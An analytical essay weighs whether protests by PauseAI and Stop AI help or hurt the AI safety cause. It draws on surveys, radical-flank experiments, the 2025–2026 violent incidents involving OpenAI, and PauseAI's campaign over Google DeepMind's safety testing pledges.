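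Even slight damage to the public's view of AI risk therefore greatly raises how likely a danger must be to justify a protest, though not so much that people should never warn the public. The same calculation helps explain why Ngo cared about the wording. If someone puts the chance that AI eventually causes a catastrophe at 20% and the chance that Llama 2 does serious damage at 1%, only a protest about the first danger meets the higher threshold.

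Ngo's five years run until September 2028, but by early 2026 there was little sign that the public felt misled. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, 42% of Americans expected AI to affect the country negatively over the next ten years, and only 17% positively. 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate it, and 8% too much. People who had tired of false alarms would presumably have wanted less regulation. The surge of sign-ups to PauseAI's British campaign in September 2026 also suggests that many people were still willing to respond to a new warning after years of protests, though it doesn't show how many others had stopped listening.

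### Partisan labels

Someone could agree with Johnston that the public ignores fine distinctions and still oppose protests for fear of polarisation, because an issue can become partisan without anyone saying anything false about it. If fear of AI came to look like a cause of the left, many conservatives might reject even a careful argument for it, and many on the left might do the same if it looked like a cause of the right. A crude slogan may appeal equally to supporters of every party. In 2023 a LessWrong commenter thought it fortunate that opinion on AI had not yet divided along party lines.

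*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how people respond to political messages about AI. In October and early November 2024, the researchers surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They randomly assigned participants to read one of three short statements attributed to a fictitious politician, or no statement. The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs from automation and AI, and promised to promote them. The pessimistic one predicted job losses and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one combined the two.

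Participants then said whether politicians should intervene, gave their reasons, and could choose to sign an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced petition. Among those who had read no statement, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The statements changed the answers by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses as a reason | Willing to sign any petition |
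|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI makes people less willing to act. Their results support this for the optimistic and balanced statements, but not for the pessimistic one, which is the closest of the three to a protester's message. The pessimistic statement increased demand for government action but had no measurable effect on willingness to sign a petition, so worrying people may not be enough to mobilise them. Many more participants said they would sign a petition than did so. Only about 3% of participants went on to sign one on Change.org.

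The researchers also found less polarisation, by which they meant that fewer people chose the optimistic and pessimistic petitions relative to the balanced one. Among people willing to sign something, the optimistic statement raised the balanced petition's share by 3.9 points and the balanced statement raised it by 6.1, while the pessimistic statement had no significant effect. The statements also tended to weaken people's existing opinions. For example, the people who became more concerned about job losses after reading the pessimistic statement were mostly optimists. The effects did not differ significantly between left and right, but the statements increased polarisation in some groups, including people over 65 and those with negative feelings about technology.

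This is encouraging for protesters, but the fictitious politician had no party. People who fear polarisation worry largely that the public will reject a message because of who supports it, and a statement without a party can't trigger that reaction. The experiment also had participants quietly read about jobs, so it doesn't show how people would respond to a crowd warning of extinction.

When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again around two months later, they found no remaining differences in policy preferences between those who had read different statements. First impressions from a news report about a protest may fade just as quickly. However, people might remember a vivid event for longer than three paragraphs of text, and the researchers noted that much had happened between the two surveys, including Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government.

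The Annenberg Public Policy Center, by contrast, asked about parties directly in its survey of 1,330 American adults between February and March 2026. In that survey, 77% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The Center also asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought she would have. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with about 75 points on immigration, inflation and the economy.

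A gap of 65 points is still very large, but it probably reflects people's views of Harris and Trump more than their views of AI. The 24-point difference between the parties on whether the government has done too little is a better measure of how divided they are on AI. Majorities in both parties held that view almost three years after the first pickets, so protests had not by then made regulation a partisan demand. They may have been too small to do so. A presidential candidate who took up the cause would do far more to tie it to one party than a march of 150 people.

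## Whether protesters look like cranks and discredit moderates

A passer-by who sees a crowd chanting outside OpenAI may decide that the protesters are cranks, and may later hear an AI safety researcher on the radio and assume that the researcher is a crank too. Opponents of protest fear both reactions, but the first need not lead to the second, and some people may trust the researcher more because of the contrast with the protesters.

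Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, worries mostly about the second reaction. In an essay that Transformer quoted in 2025, he argued that a popular movement "exposes reasonable AI safety organisations to association with perceived crackpot protesters". According to Transformer's 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Leicht thinks the field's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both.

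### How protesters look to strangers

In an EA Forum thread about criticisms of PauseAI, one commenter complained that the group's "juvenile stunts" made other advocates of AI safety look less serious. The commenter said protesters called the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic evil. When another reader asked for evidence, the commenter found a video in which the crowd chanted "sucks" about several AI companies and "reckless" about two chief executives. The commenter admitted they might have misremembered. A third reader thought "reckless" was tame for a protest chant, and could easily imagine a movement that chanted it still winning an international pause.

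The critic got the words of the chants wrong, which weakens the charge. But the critic knew the subject well and still remembered the chants as harsher than they were, so a stranger who paid less attention might do the same.

Another commenter compared AI policy to a professional football match that an amateur tries to join. The professionals have to spend energy making up for the amateur's mistakes, and the other team thinks less of the professionals as a result. A supporter of protest replied that none of these professionals was trying to score. Someone called that completely false but said they couldn't say more, and the supporter answered that the secrecy was part of the problem. The comparison implies that protesters embarrass the professionals in front of officials and lobbyists, who may judge protesters quite differently than the public does.

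*The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, a LessWrong post from early 2025, urged advocates to take their case to ordinary people, but warned that PauseAI was protesting too soon and that many people would first hear of the risk from "those crazy fringe protestors". A critic in the discussion argued that most people are instinctively wary of an organised group that has gathered to oppose something, especially if the cause sounds weird. Unlike a leaflet, which can link to a careful argument, a protest conveys little about its cause, so onlookers can't tell whether the people behind it are thoughtful and have expert support. The critic added that an AI company could then pay for articles that associated PauseAI with vandalism by environmental activists, or with violence.

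An organiser from PauseAI replied that the critic was projecting a rationalist's fears onto everyone else. The organiser said that rationalists tend to divide people into those for and against technology, and so might connect PauseAI with the Unabomber, who sent mail bombs in a campaign against industrial society, but that few other people would. The critic asked whether the organiser had checked this by reading the research or polling bystanders. The organiser said no good dataset existed and expressed confidence in their own model of social change.

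A volunteer who ran PauseAI's welcome meetings suggested that the critic put on one of the group's T-shirts, hand out leaflets in a busy street and record what happened. The volunteer predicted that strangers would be most suspicious if they thought the leaflets were in favour of AI, and that the most common objection would be that nothing could be done. The volunteer expected between a quarter and a half of people to be open to the idea of extinction or to have heard of it already. Most of the rest wouldn't argue, but would pay more attention to unemployment or deepfakes. The critic welcomed this as the kind of information they had been looking for.

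The volunteer's account is still weak evidence. People are often polite to someone who hands them a leaflet, and talking with one volunteer is a much gentler introduction than meeting a crowd with a megaphone. But the volunteer was reporting experience, while the fear of an association with bombers rested on one reader's guess about what other people would think. Under the original post, someone asked for evidence that small protests help. A PauseAI supporter replied that the idea that they backfire was "baseless", and neither side cited a study in that exchange.

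How protesters actually look may matter less than what onlookers expect. Transformer's reporter saw mostly earnest white men at the March 2026 march in San Francisco, with signs such as "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER". Some online coverage instead used an AI-generated picture of a pink-haired woman screaming into a megaphone in front of a banner about jobs. The real signs would have puzzled most people, but readers of that coverage rejected or admired a stereotypical protester who had not been there.

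### Whether silence makes the warning less believable

Supporters of protest can also argue that it is strange to expect a catastrophe and never protest. Someone who says AI may soon kill everyone, but carries on with an ordinary career, may seem not to mean it. An organiser for Stop AI wrote in 2024 that too many people were standing on the sidelines while worrying that everyone could soon die. PauseAI's volunteer thought newcomers looked for groups that backed their words with effort.

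People in AI safety have noticed that their field can look insincere. Transformer described a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts, in which the researcher Daniel Filan compared the AI labs to oil companies. If people who were very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, he said, "you might think that something was going wrong". Richard Ngo said that outsiders found it hard to know how far to trust the community's stated motives.

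But people stay away from protests for many reasons besides insincerity. They may dislike crowds or expect the protest to do harm. Holly Elmore said on a podcast in 2024 that people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". A researcher who gave up a better-paid job to work on the problem has also shown some commitment, though in a way that few strangers will see.

Protesting can show that people mean what they say, but this answers a charge of hypocrisy better than a charge of crankiness, because cranks are usually sincere. Few onlookers would doubt that a man wearing a sandwich board about the end of the world believes its message, but his presence in the street gives them no reason to think he is right. Protesters need support from scientists to show that they know what they are talking about.

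### Blockades without a scientific consensus

Stop AI went furthest to show that it meant what it said. Before a sit-in at OpenAI's gate on 21 October 2024, one of the group's organisers explained the plan on the EA Forum. Members would block the gate peacefully, go back after each arrest, and continue until a court held them on remand. At trial they would plead necessity, a defence for people who break the law in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. Climate activists had tried this defence with mixed results. The organiser hoped that if it succeeded, members could block OpenAI's doors as often as they liked. Even if it failed, a small group could be "a thorn in OpenAI's side" and draw attention to what the company was doing.

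Some members have been jailed. Fortune reported that Guido Reichstadter was booked into the San Francisco county jail in December 2025, accused of breaking a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises. *Regain Your Humanity* (International Business Times UK, August 2026) called Wynd Kaufmyn, who had locked OpenAI's doors during a protest, the first person jailed for protesting against AI.

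The necessity defence requires an emergency, so the organisers had a strong reason to make the danger sound certain. Their press release for the October blockade put the probability that artificial general intelligence would cause human extinction at over 99%, in bold red type. It also cited polls in which AI experts gave figures between 14% and 30%. One reader warned that the organisers would look like "an easily dismissible crank" if they contradicted the experts and stated their own opinion as fact. The reader added that climate protesters had a wealth of scientific work to point to. One of the organisers accepted most of the reader's advice, which included using fewer exclamation marks and testing the release on people who had never heard of AI safety.

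In the thread about PauseAI, another critic extended this objection to the whole movement. The critic argued that copying climate activists was premature because scientists didn't agree about AI as they did about the climate, and compared it to holding an Extinction Rebellion protest in the mid-nineteenth century. The critic also said that people who blocked an AI company's door while talking about extinction would look like a caricature of doomsayers.

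The comparison exaggerates. Leading AI scientists signed the statement on extinction risk in May 2023, the same month as PauseAI's first protests. A protester can therefore reasonably say that many experts take the danger seriously, but not that they agree it is almost certain. A defender of Stop AI also pointed out that Extinction Rebellion goes beyond what most climate scientists would say about human extinction, and has been successful anyway. The same defender thought that few people check protesters' claims against what experts say. But those who do probably include journalists and officials, so a group that gives a figure of 99% could still lose the listeners it most needs.

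### What experiments show about disruptive protest

Psychologists have tested how people react to blockades, though not to blockades of AI companies. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff ran six experiments for *The activist's dilemma* (2020), three of them preregistered, with 3,399 participants in total (Dolan, *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support*, 2020). They recruited Americans online and showed them accounts of protests for causes that included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. They called a protest extreme if people perceived it as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both.

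In all six experiments, people supported a movement less if its protests were more extreme. In five, they also supported its central cause less. Their politics made little difference, and even people who already sympathised with a movement reacted this way. Participants tended to see extreme actions as immoral, and to feel less emotionally connected to the protesters and identify with them less. Feinberg told Dolan that extreme protests against Trump made people more willing to support him.

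Activists may be bad at predicting how the public will react to their tactics, so an organiser's confidence is not much of a guide to what strangers will think. In a pilot study described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the same researchers surveyed 121 activists. All but seven were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics, and the activists generally believed that such tactics would increase public support.

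These results are stronger evidence against Stop AI's blockades than against PauseAI's placards. The researchers compared milder protests with extreme tactics such as blocking highways, vandalism and inflammatory language. A lawful rally with speeches is close to the milder protests, which did better. Stanford Social Innovation Review stresses that the experiments cover protest that is nonviolent but very disruptive, so the finding can also apply to groups that renounce violence.

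James Ozden, who studies protest movements at the research group Social Change Lab, has objected that participants in such experiments have to read about the protest. Outside the laboratory, he points out in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, a set of notes on the research, a disruptive protest reaches far more people than a quiet one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rally wins over 2% of the 10,000 people who hear about it, and a blockade wins over 1% of 200,000. The blockade gains 2,000 supporters and the rally only 200. If the blockade instead puts off 1% of its audience, publicity makes the loss bigger. The objection works only if disruption still persuades people, even if less well than a rally does.

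Most of the studies of climate protests suggest that disruption makes people think less of the activists but doesn't reduce support for their cause. Anthropocene Magazine (2025) describes two studies by Nylund and colleagues, one of 178 Australian psychology students and one of 511 people in Britain. Participants read about either a peaceful rally or protesters who blockaded property and sprayed it with paint. The extreme tactics alienated people from the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that the tactics reduced support for the wider movement or for climate action. A survey experiment by Joly and colleagues likewise found that people disliked obstructive protests, but that the protests didn't significantly affect support for the protesters' goals.

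The British group Just Stop Oil, notorious for blocking roads and throwing soup at a painting, provides a real-world test. Social Change Lab commissioned three surveys of about 2,000 people each around the group's April 2022 protests and found no loss of support for climate policies. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, which combined surveys with an analysis of news coverage, concluded that the group had won considerable publicity without turning the public or policymakers against Britain's net-zero policies, but that its effect on support for the climate movement was more ambiguous.

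Feinberg and his co-authors think an extreme protest is unlikely to change opinions on a cause that people have debated for years. Most people had made up their minds about climate change long before Just Stop Oil existed. Far fewer have a settled view of extinction from AI, so a blockade of an AI lab could do more to shape opinion, in either direction.

### How radicals affect support for moderates

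The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" for the effect of a movement's radical groups on support for its moderate ones. It can be positive or negative, and Leicht fears the negative kind, in which radicals make moderates less popular. As Waging Nonviolence (2022) recounts, Haines studied donations to seven major American civil rights organisations in the 1950s and 1960s. He found that as more radical groups became active, white donors gave more to moderate ones such as the NAACP. But it is hard to tell from historical records whether radical action or moderate gains came first, since radicals sometimes turn to drastic tactics because moderates are already gaining ground.

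*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) used experiments to get around this problem. Two of the three researchers had worked on *The activist's dilemma*. The team asked 1,116 Americans to read about two animal rights groups. In different versions, the first group wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all use of animals for food, and used either peaceful demonstrations or radical tactics. When the group used radical tactics, it blocked offices, poured blood and entrails over streets and delivery trucks, and in some cases advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group that held peaceful demonstrations.

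The preregistered second experiment repeated this with 1,656 people and two climate groups. The first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its radical version damaged companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The table gives average support for the moderate group in each case.

| What people read about the other group | Support for the moderate animal group (7-point scale) | Support for the moderate climate group (100-point scale) |
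|---|---|---|
| Moderate demands, peaceful tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate demands, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical demands, peaceful tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical demands, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Overall, radical tactics by one group raised support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 in the first experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the second. In the second, they also raised people's willingness to sign the moderate group's petition or attend its events by about four points out of 100. People saw the moderate group as less radical by comparison, so they identified with it more. Republicans and Democrats responded similarly.

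These gains are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them by 0.95 points, about four times what the moderates gained. Neither experiment found that radical tactics reduced support for the movement's wider aims.

The third row of the table is the closest to PauseAI, which makes a sweeping demand but protests lawfully. Radical demands made people much less supportive of the group that made them but had no significant effect on support for the moderate group. These results therefore give no sign that PauseAI's demand for a global halt would discredit a think tank with a milder proposal. The last row is closer to Stop AI, although Stop AI's members sat in doorways and didn't throw anything. In the animal rights experiment, support for the moderates was almost the same when a group with radical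 demands also used radical tactics (5.17 instead of 5.12). The moderates gained more in the climate experiment, but the difference between the two experiments may be due to chance.

### The Just Stop Oil survey

Social Change Lab then looked for the same effect in a real campaign. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for a week by climbing the gantries above it. Ozden described the results that December in an EA Forum post, *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups* (JamesÖz, 2022), and Ostarek and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2024. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,741 people just before the protests and 1,415 of them again in the following two weeks. It asked them about Just Stop Oil, climate policies and Friends of the Earth, a long-established, more moderate environmental group.

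Support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown the most tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth (p = 0.007) and to identify with it more (p = 0.004), but they were no more willing to donate, sign a petition or attend an event for it. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was also not associated with more support for climate policies. If anything, support for those policies fell slightly among people who had felt little connection to Friends of the Earth and rose slightly among those who had felt a strong connection. Ozden called this polarisation weak and tentative.

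The protests also overlapped with COP27, a United Nations climate summit that probably increased interest in climate groups in general. Ozden argued that the summit couldn't explain why growing awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with support for Friends of the Earth but not for climate policies. But if the reported estimates are in the survey's own units, the average rise in awareness accounts for only about a third of the rise in support for Friends of the Earth.

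Awareness is also hard to measure. In the comments, a grantmaker called Sanjay doubted that 92% of people had heard of Just Stop Oil. He suspected that people who liked to seem well informed about the environment might both claim to know the group and say they supported Friends of the Earth. Ozden agreed that the figure was too high, and said about 60% of respondents had claimed to know an organisation that didn't exist. Surveying the same people twice reduces this problem, because someone who exaggerates both times doesn't appear to change. The result is consistent with the experiments, but would be weak evidence on its own.

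### When radicals help and when they hurt

The effect seems to depend heavily on whether people can tell the groups apart. Simpson and colleagues expect it to grow if moderates publicly distance themselves from radicals, and to shrink or turn negative if opponents persuade the public that they are all one group. Timing may also matter, because participants read about both groups within minutes of each other, which makes the contrast easy to see. Someone who hears about a blockade in March and a policy institute in June may remember only that both had something to do with AI. There was a hint of this in the climate experiment, where radical tactics had a slightly negative direct effect on support for the moderates once the researchers accounted for how popular people thought the moderates were.

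*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of violent groups in two more experiments. In the first, 485 people in Britain read about students protesting against a university's cuts to vegetarian catering. The articles described two peaceful groups, two violent ones, or one of each. The peaceful group gained support when paired with a violent one. In the second, 455 people read about a campaign against fracking in the United States. The main effect was a loss of support for the violent group, and the peaceful one gained little. People who sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the choice of tactics.

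Moderates came to no harm in either experiment, but studies of real events are less reassuring. Dasch and colleagues cite research on protests against austerity in Barcelona, where an unexpected riot reduced support for the movement, and on the United States in the 1960s, where violent protests moved some white voters towards the Republicans. The article shown to participants in an experiment makes clear who did what, but news of a riot often doesn't. Voters also choose between parties, not factions of a movement. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that radicals can bring attention that benefits everyone, but that the whole movement may seem "tarnished" if people do violent things.

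### Whether the results carry over to AI

People can prefer a moderate group to a radical one only if they know the moderate group exists. About half of Britain supported Friends of the Earth before the motorway protests began, but Akshyae Singh, who runs a programme for makers of AI safety videos, told Transformer that most of the public's response to the AI safety community was "Who are you guys?" A blockade of OpenAI therefore can't send many people towards a moderate group they already know. Ozden himself thought the positive effect might work best in large movements, where the distinction between radicals and moderates is much clearer.

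Several commenters on Ozden's post doubted that the results would hold for less popular causes. Jamie Harris thought that radical campaigns could force politicians to act on something the public already wanted, but might backfire without that support. Matt Ball, an animal advocate, said that a minority of activists had poisoned the word "vegan" in the United States. Another commenter reasoned that if disruption pushes sceptics and supporters further apart, a cause with more sceptics than supporters will lose more people than it gains. Ozden replied that on an unfamiliar issue most people are neither sceptics nor supporters. A radical protest makes them take a side, and there is little evidence on how many choose each side.

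Both descriptions partly fit AI. The Annenberg survey found that regulation is popular, so the public largely agrees with protesters who ask for stronger rules. But Transformer cites a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic in which existential risk came last among people's concerns about AI in every demographic group. A protest about safety rules may therefore work more like a climate protest, and a protest about extinction more like one for animal rights.

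Insulate Britain is perhaps the nearest precedent for protests about a neglected subject. The group blocked major roads in 2021 to demand better-insulated homes, and the public disliked it. Insulate Britain said its direct action had failed, but Social Change Lab credits it with greatly raising the profile of home insulation and helping more moderate groups win policy changes. The comparison with AI is imperfect, though, because home insulation isn't a strange idea and the public already knew that draughty houses existed.

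What counts as radical also varies from place to place. Minh Nguyen, who had organised climate protests in Singapore, commented on Ozden's post that standing alone in the street for 15 minutes was radical there, because the police must approve even a solo protest. A few placards can seem extreme to insiders in a field that has mostly worked through papers and private meetings. The public is used to them, so insiders may overestimate how shocking PauseAI looks.

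### The threat of 2025 and the attack of 2026

The evidence that protest harms moderates is strongest when the protest is violent, and two incidents have connected violence with groups that protest at AI labs. During the lockdown at OpenAI in November 2025, the company told staff in a message that someone from Stop AI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees", according to a Wired report relayed in *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices Following Alleged Threat From Activist* (Jacobine, 2025). The company's security team said there was no sign of an active threat. According to the technology site Techdirt, Stop AI named the activist the next day as its co-founder, Sam Kirchner. Before he disappeared, he had reportedly said that he was no longer part of the group.

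According to Fortune, Kirchner disappeared after allegedly assaulting another Stop AI leader in a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI said that month that it had removed Kirchner and Reichstadter in 2025 and had always practiced nonviolent activism, and that its current leaders were committed to nonviolence "in both actions and statements".

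In the second incident, early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in, and reportedly found a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about extinction from AI. Transformer reported that he had also posted 34 messages over a couple of years on PauseAI's public Discord server. PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". In July, ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that a judge had set a date for his preliminary hearing and that new details about his mental health had emerged in court.

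Neither incident took place at a protest. Anyone can join a public chat server, so the suspect's 34 messages are evidence of his interest in PauseAI's cause but not of encouragement from the group. He might have read the same warnings about extinction in books and blogs even if nobody had ever picketed a lab. Police also arrested two people, reportedly unconnected to the suspect, for shooting at Altman's house within 48 hours of the first attack. Transformer found that people concerned with AI safety quickly condemned the violence while many other internet users cheered it, so hostility to AI executives extends well beyond the movement.

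Transformer suggests that organised protest may prevent violence by giving angry people something else to do. It notes that decades of climate activism have not led to the attacks on oil executives that one might have expected. The suggestion is plausible, but a protest group can also bring angry people together, and two incidents are far too few to show which effect is larger. Kirchner's case does show that a group's commitment to nonviolence doesn't guarantee that every leader will keep to it.

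The incidents are better evidence of how readily people group protesters together. After the attack on Altman's home, Fortune covered PauseAI and Stop AI in a single article as groups facing questions, although PauseAI forbids the blockades that Stop AI is known for. Moderate organisations have also had to deal with inflammatory language. The Center for AI Safety, the research organisation behind the 2023 statement on extinction, hired the broadcaster John Sherman to lead its public engagement. It parted with him about two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the labs down. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI down. The Center distanced itself quickly, which Simpson and colleagues would expect to protect a moderate group.

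By the summer of 2026, protesters with no evident connection to PauseAI or Stop AI were also using dramatic tactics. In July, two groups laid body bags outside OpenAI's headquarters over its work with the US military. Dellinger (2026) explained in *Body Bags Found Outside OpenAI HQ* that the display was not a threat, but the rest of the headline was about executives increasingly fearing for their lives. In August, police removed 13 students who had occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). If PauseAI had stopped protesting, AI safety researchers would still have risked being associated with these protesters, and the public would have had one fewer example of a lawful protest for comparison.

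## Whether protest costs the labs' cooperation

Some opponents worried more about how people at the labs would react to protests than about how the public would. When the engineer from Portland proposed picketing OpenAI in 2023, a LessWrong reader replied that protests create an "us vs. them" mentality. If outsiders made OpenAI choose whether to be for or against AI development, the reader wrote, it would choose development, hold that position more firmly and become less open to cooperating on safety. The reader preferred quiet efforts to make the company more cautious, such as those of ARC Evals, which tested AI models for dangerous abilities and later became the independent organisation METR.

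The argument has three premises: that private work with the labs makes AI safer, that protests make the labs' staff or managers less willing to take part in it, and that this loss outweighs the benefits of the pressure protests create. Someone could accept the first two and still favour protest. Suppose that private cooperation cuts the chance of a catastrophe by two percentage points, and that a picket makes the labs 5% less cooperative. The picket then adds a tenth of a percentage point to the risk, but is still worthwhile if its pressure on the labs reduces the risk by more than that.

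The LessWrong reader expected the pressure to achieve very little, because protests work best when they express a mass movement and there was no sign of one against OpenAI. Another reader explained that a large crowd has power when its target depends on the people in it, since people who can turn up together can also refuse to do other things together. OpenAI didn't need the protesters to like it, but the labs do depend on their own researchers, and several supporters of protest hoped to reach those researchers.

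### Whether private work makes AI safer

METR's later history supports the case for quiet work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "such as METR" ongoing access like that of employees. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic could still carry out this commitment badly. But outsiders who only protest can't inspect a training process, so it would be a real loss if protests led the company to withdraw this access.

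A 2024 post on the EA Forum argued that at OpenAI there was no goodwill left to lose. According to its author, OpenAI had recruited researchers as a non-profit with a promise of safe AI, then pushed out its safety researchers and became a for-profit company. Safety researchers used to say that they could improve things from the inside and didn't want to ruin the relationship. The author thought this was no longer possible, and that standing by would signal to OpenAI's executives that they could get away with what they had done.

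Even if all of this is right, it applies to only one company, and it supports outside pressure in general more than it supports pickets. The author suggested lawsuits, complaints to regulators, messages to politicians, donations to campaign groups and public demonstrations of a model going wrong. Two years later, OpenAI's chief scientist signed an open letter on safety and the company endorsed it, so some of its leaders were evidently still willing to discuss the subject with outsiders.

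*Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) presents a stronger challenge to private persuasion. In it, research scientist Alexander Matt Turner describes spending several months trying to stop Google from selling AI to the US military without restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Turner decided against sit-ins and strikes because Google had already ignored a large petition and its executives had probably prepared for the usual tactics. Instead, Turner emailed three chief executives within the company, who never replied, and invited Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to lunch. About 250 colleagues signed a private petition to Dean. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms, which Demis Hassabis passed to senior policy staff. Google signed the deal anyway, and Turner resigned.

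Turner left most private conversations out of the account and warns that readers can't check the descriptions of them. The dispute was also about a military contract, and the Pentagon was pressing every lab hard on it. A request for better safety tests would probably have met less resistance. Still, Turner had a job at the company, access to senior people and the support of many colleagues. If that wasn't enough, the labs' goodwill may help least when safety conflicts with something they badly want. This doesn't show that a protest outside would have worked better.

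### How lab staff react

In the 2023 thread, one reader feared that the picket would make OpenAI more resistant. A supporter of the picket asked whether that reader would say the same about climate activists and fossil-fuel companies. Few people think campaigners should stop criticising oil companies to stay on good terms with them. But campaigners against AI labs have more to lose, because AI safety researchers often need access to a lab's models and to the people who train them, whereas climate scientists can study the atmosphere without an oil company's help.

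The effect of protest on labs' cooperation may depend on why they cooperate. A company that lets outsiders test its models as a favour might stop if those outsiders, or people like them, insult it. If it does so because its customers, regulators or employees expect it, a small protest is unlikely to make it stop.

Some evidence suggests that protesters find it harder to talk to lab staff. A PauseAI volunteer who had left a career in machine learning wrote that they struggled to get engaged two-way conversation with people at the leading labs, and called this a trade-off. The volunteer was replying to an essay by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris about the advantages of being a moderate. Protesters can also end the conversation themselves. In a farewell post on the EA Forum, Holly Elmore of PauseAI US wrote that she could not be friends with people who worked for an AI lab, though they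 could always get in touch to "spill dirt" or for help with leaving. A reader who had donated $30,000 to PauseAI replied that writing off people like them was a mistake.

Other organisers tried to stay on good terms with the labs. On the EA Forum, organisers of an early protest outside Google DeepMind promised "respectful, cooperative conversations" and planned to offer leaflets to staff. By 2026 some were inviting staff to join. An EA Forum user who promoted a march past OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 11 July told the labs' employees that by joining they would be supporting a goal their companies had already endorsed in principle. The user argued that nurses and artists could ask the labs to slow down, but only employees could say that they understood the systems, were building them, and still wanted to slow down.

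Supporters also claim that outside pressure strengthens employees who are already worried, by giving them an occasion to raise the subject at work and giving managers a reason to listen. This is plausible, but most reports of how staff respond come from the protesters. Employees who sympathise may stop to talk, while those who are annoyed will probably walk past, so these reports are likely to overstate support.

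### The 2025 protest at Google DeepMind

The protest outside Google DeepMind in June 2025 is a good test of the argument, because the protesters accused the company of neglecting the kind of outside testing that advocates of quiet work valued. Google and other companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* relied on two of these commitments: to assess a model's risks before deploying it, considering outside evaluations "as appropriate", and to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders took part. The commitments were voluntary, and no government enforced them.

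On 25 March 2025 Google let anyone use its new model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, for free, but published nothing about its safety testing. Gemini's head of product explained that the release was experimental. In April a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the model had been tested before release. According to PauseAI, the spokesperson did not answer direct questions about the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Google published its first safety report 22 days after the release. On 28 April it added that external testers had taken part but did not name them.

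PauseAI accused Google of breaking the spirit of its commitment on risk assessment and the letter of its commitment to explain the role of outsiders, such as governments. The second charge is stronger. The words "as appropriate" in the risk assessment commitment let Google decide which evaluations to consider, but Google had no such freedom about explaining the role of governments. It could have kept that promise by saying that no government had tested the model.

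The demands in PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) were modest for a group that wants a global halt. It asked Google to:

- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it
- publish a timetable for safety reports on all future models
- state which government agencies and independent testers examined each model, and when

PauseAI admitted that existing models couldn't cause mass destruction but said it feared the precedent. The volunteer who had struggled to talk to lab staff wrote that the campaign had considered how DeepMind's employees would feel.

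After the protest, PauseAI's British members emailed their MPs, and on 29 August the group published an open letter to Hassabis from 60 members of both houses of Parliament. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes a company spokesperson as saying that Google DeepMind was keeping its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by the AI Security Institute. The company gave TIME the names of three outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and said it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the Institute only after releasing it. *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*, an EA Forum post about the letter, called this the first confirmation that the Institute had not had access before the release.

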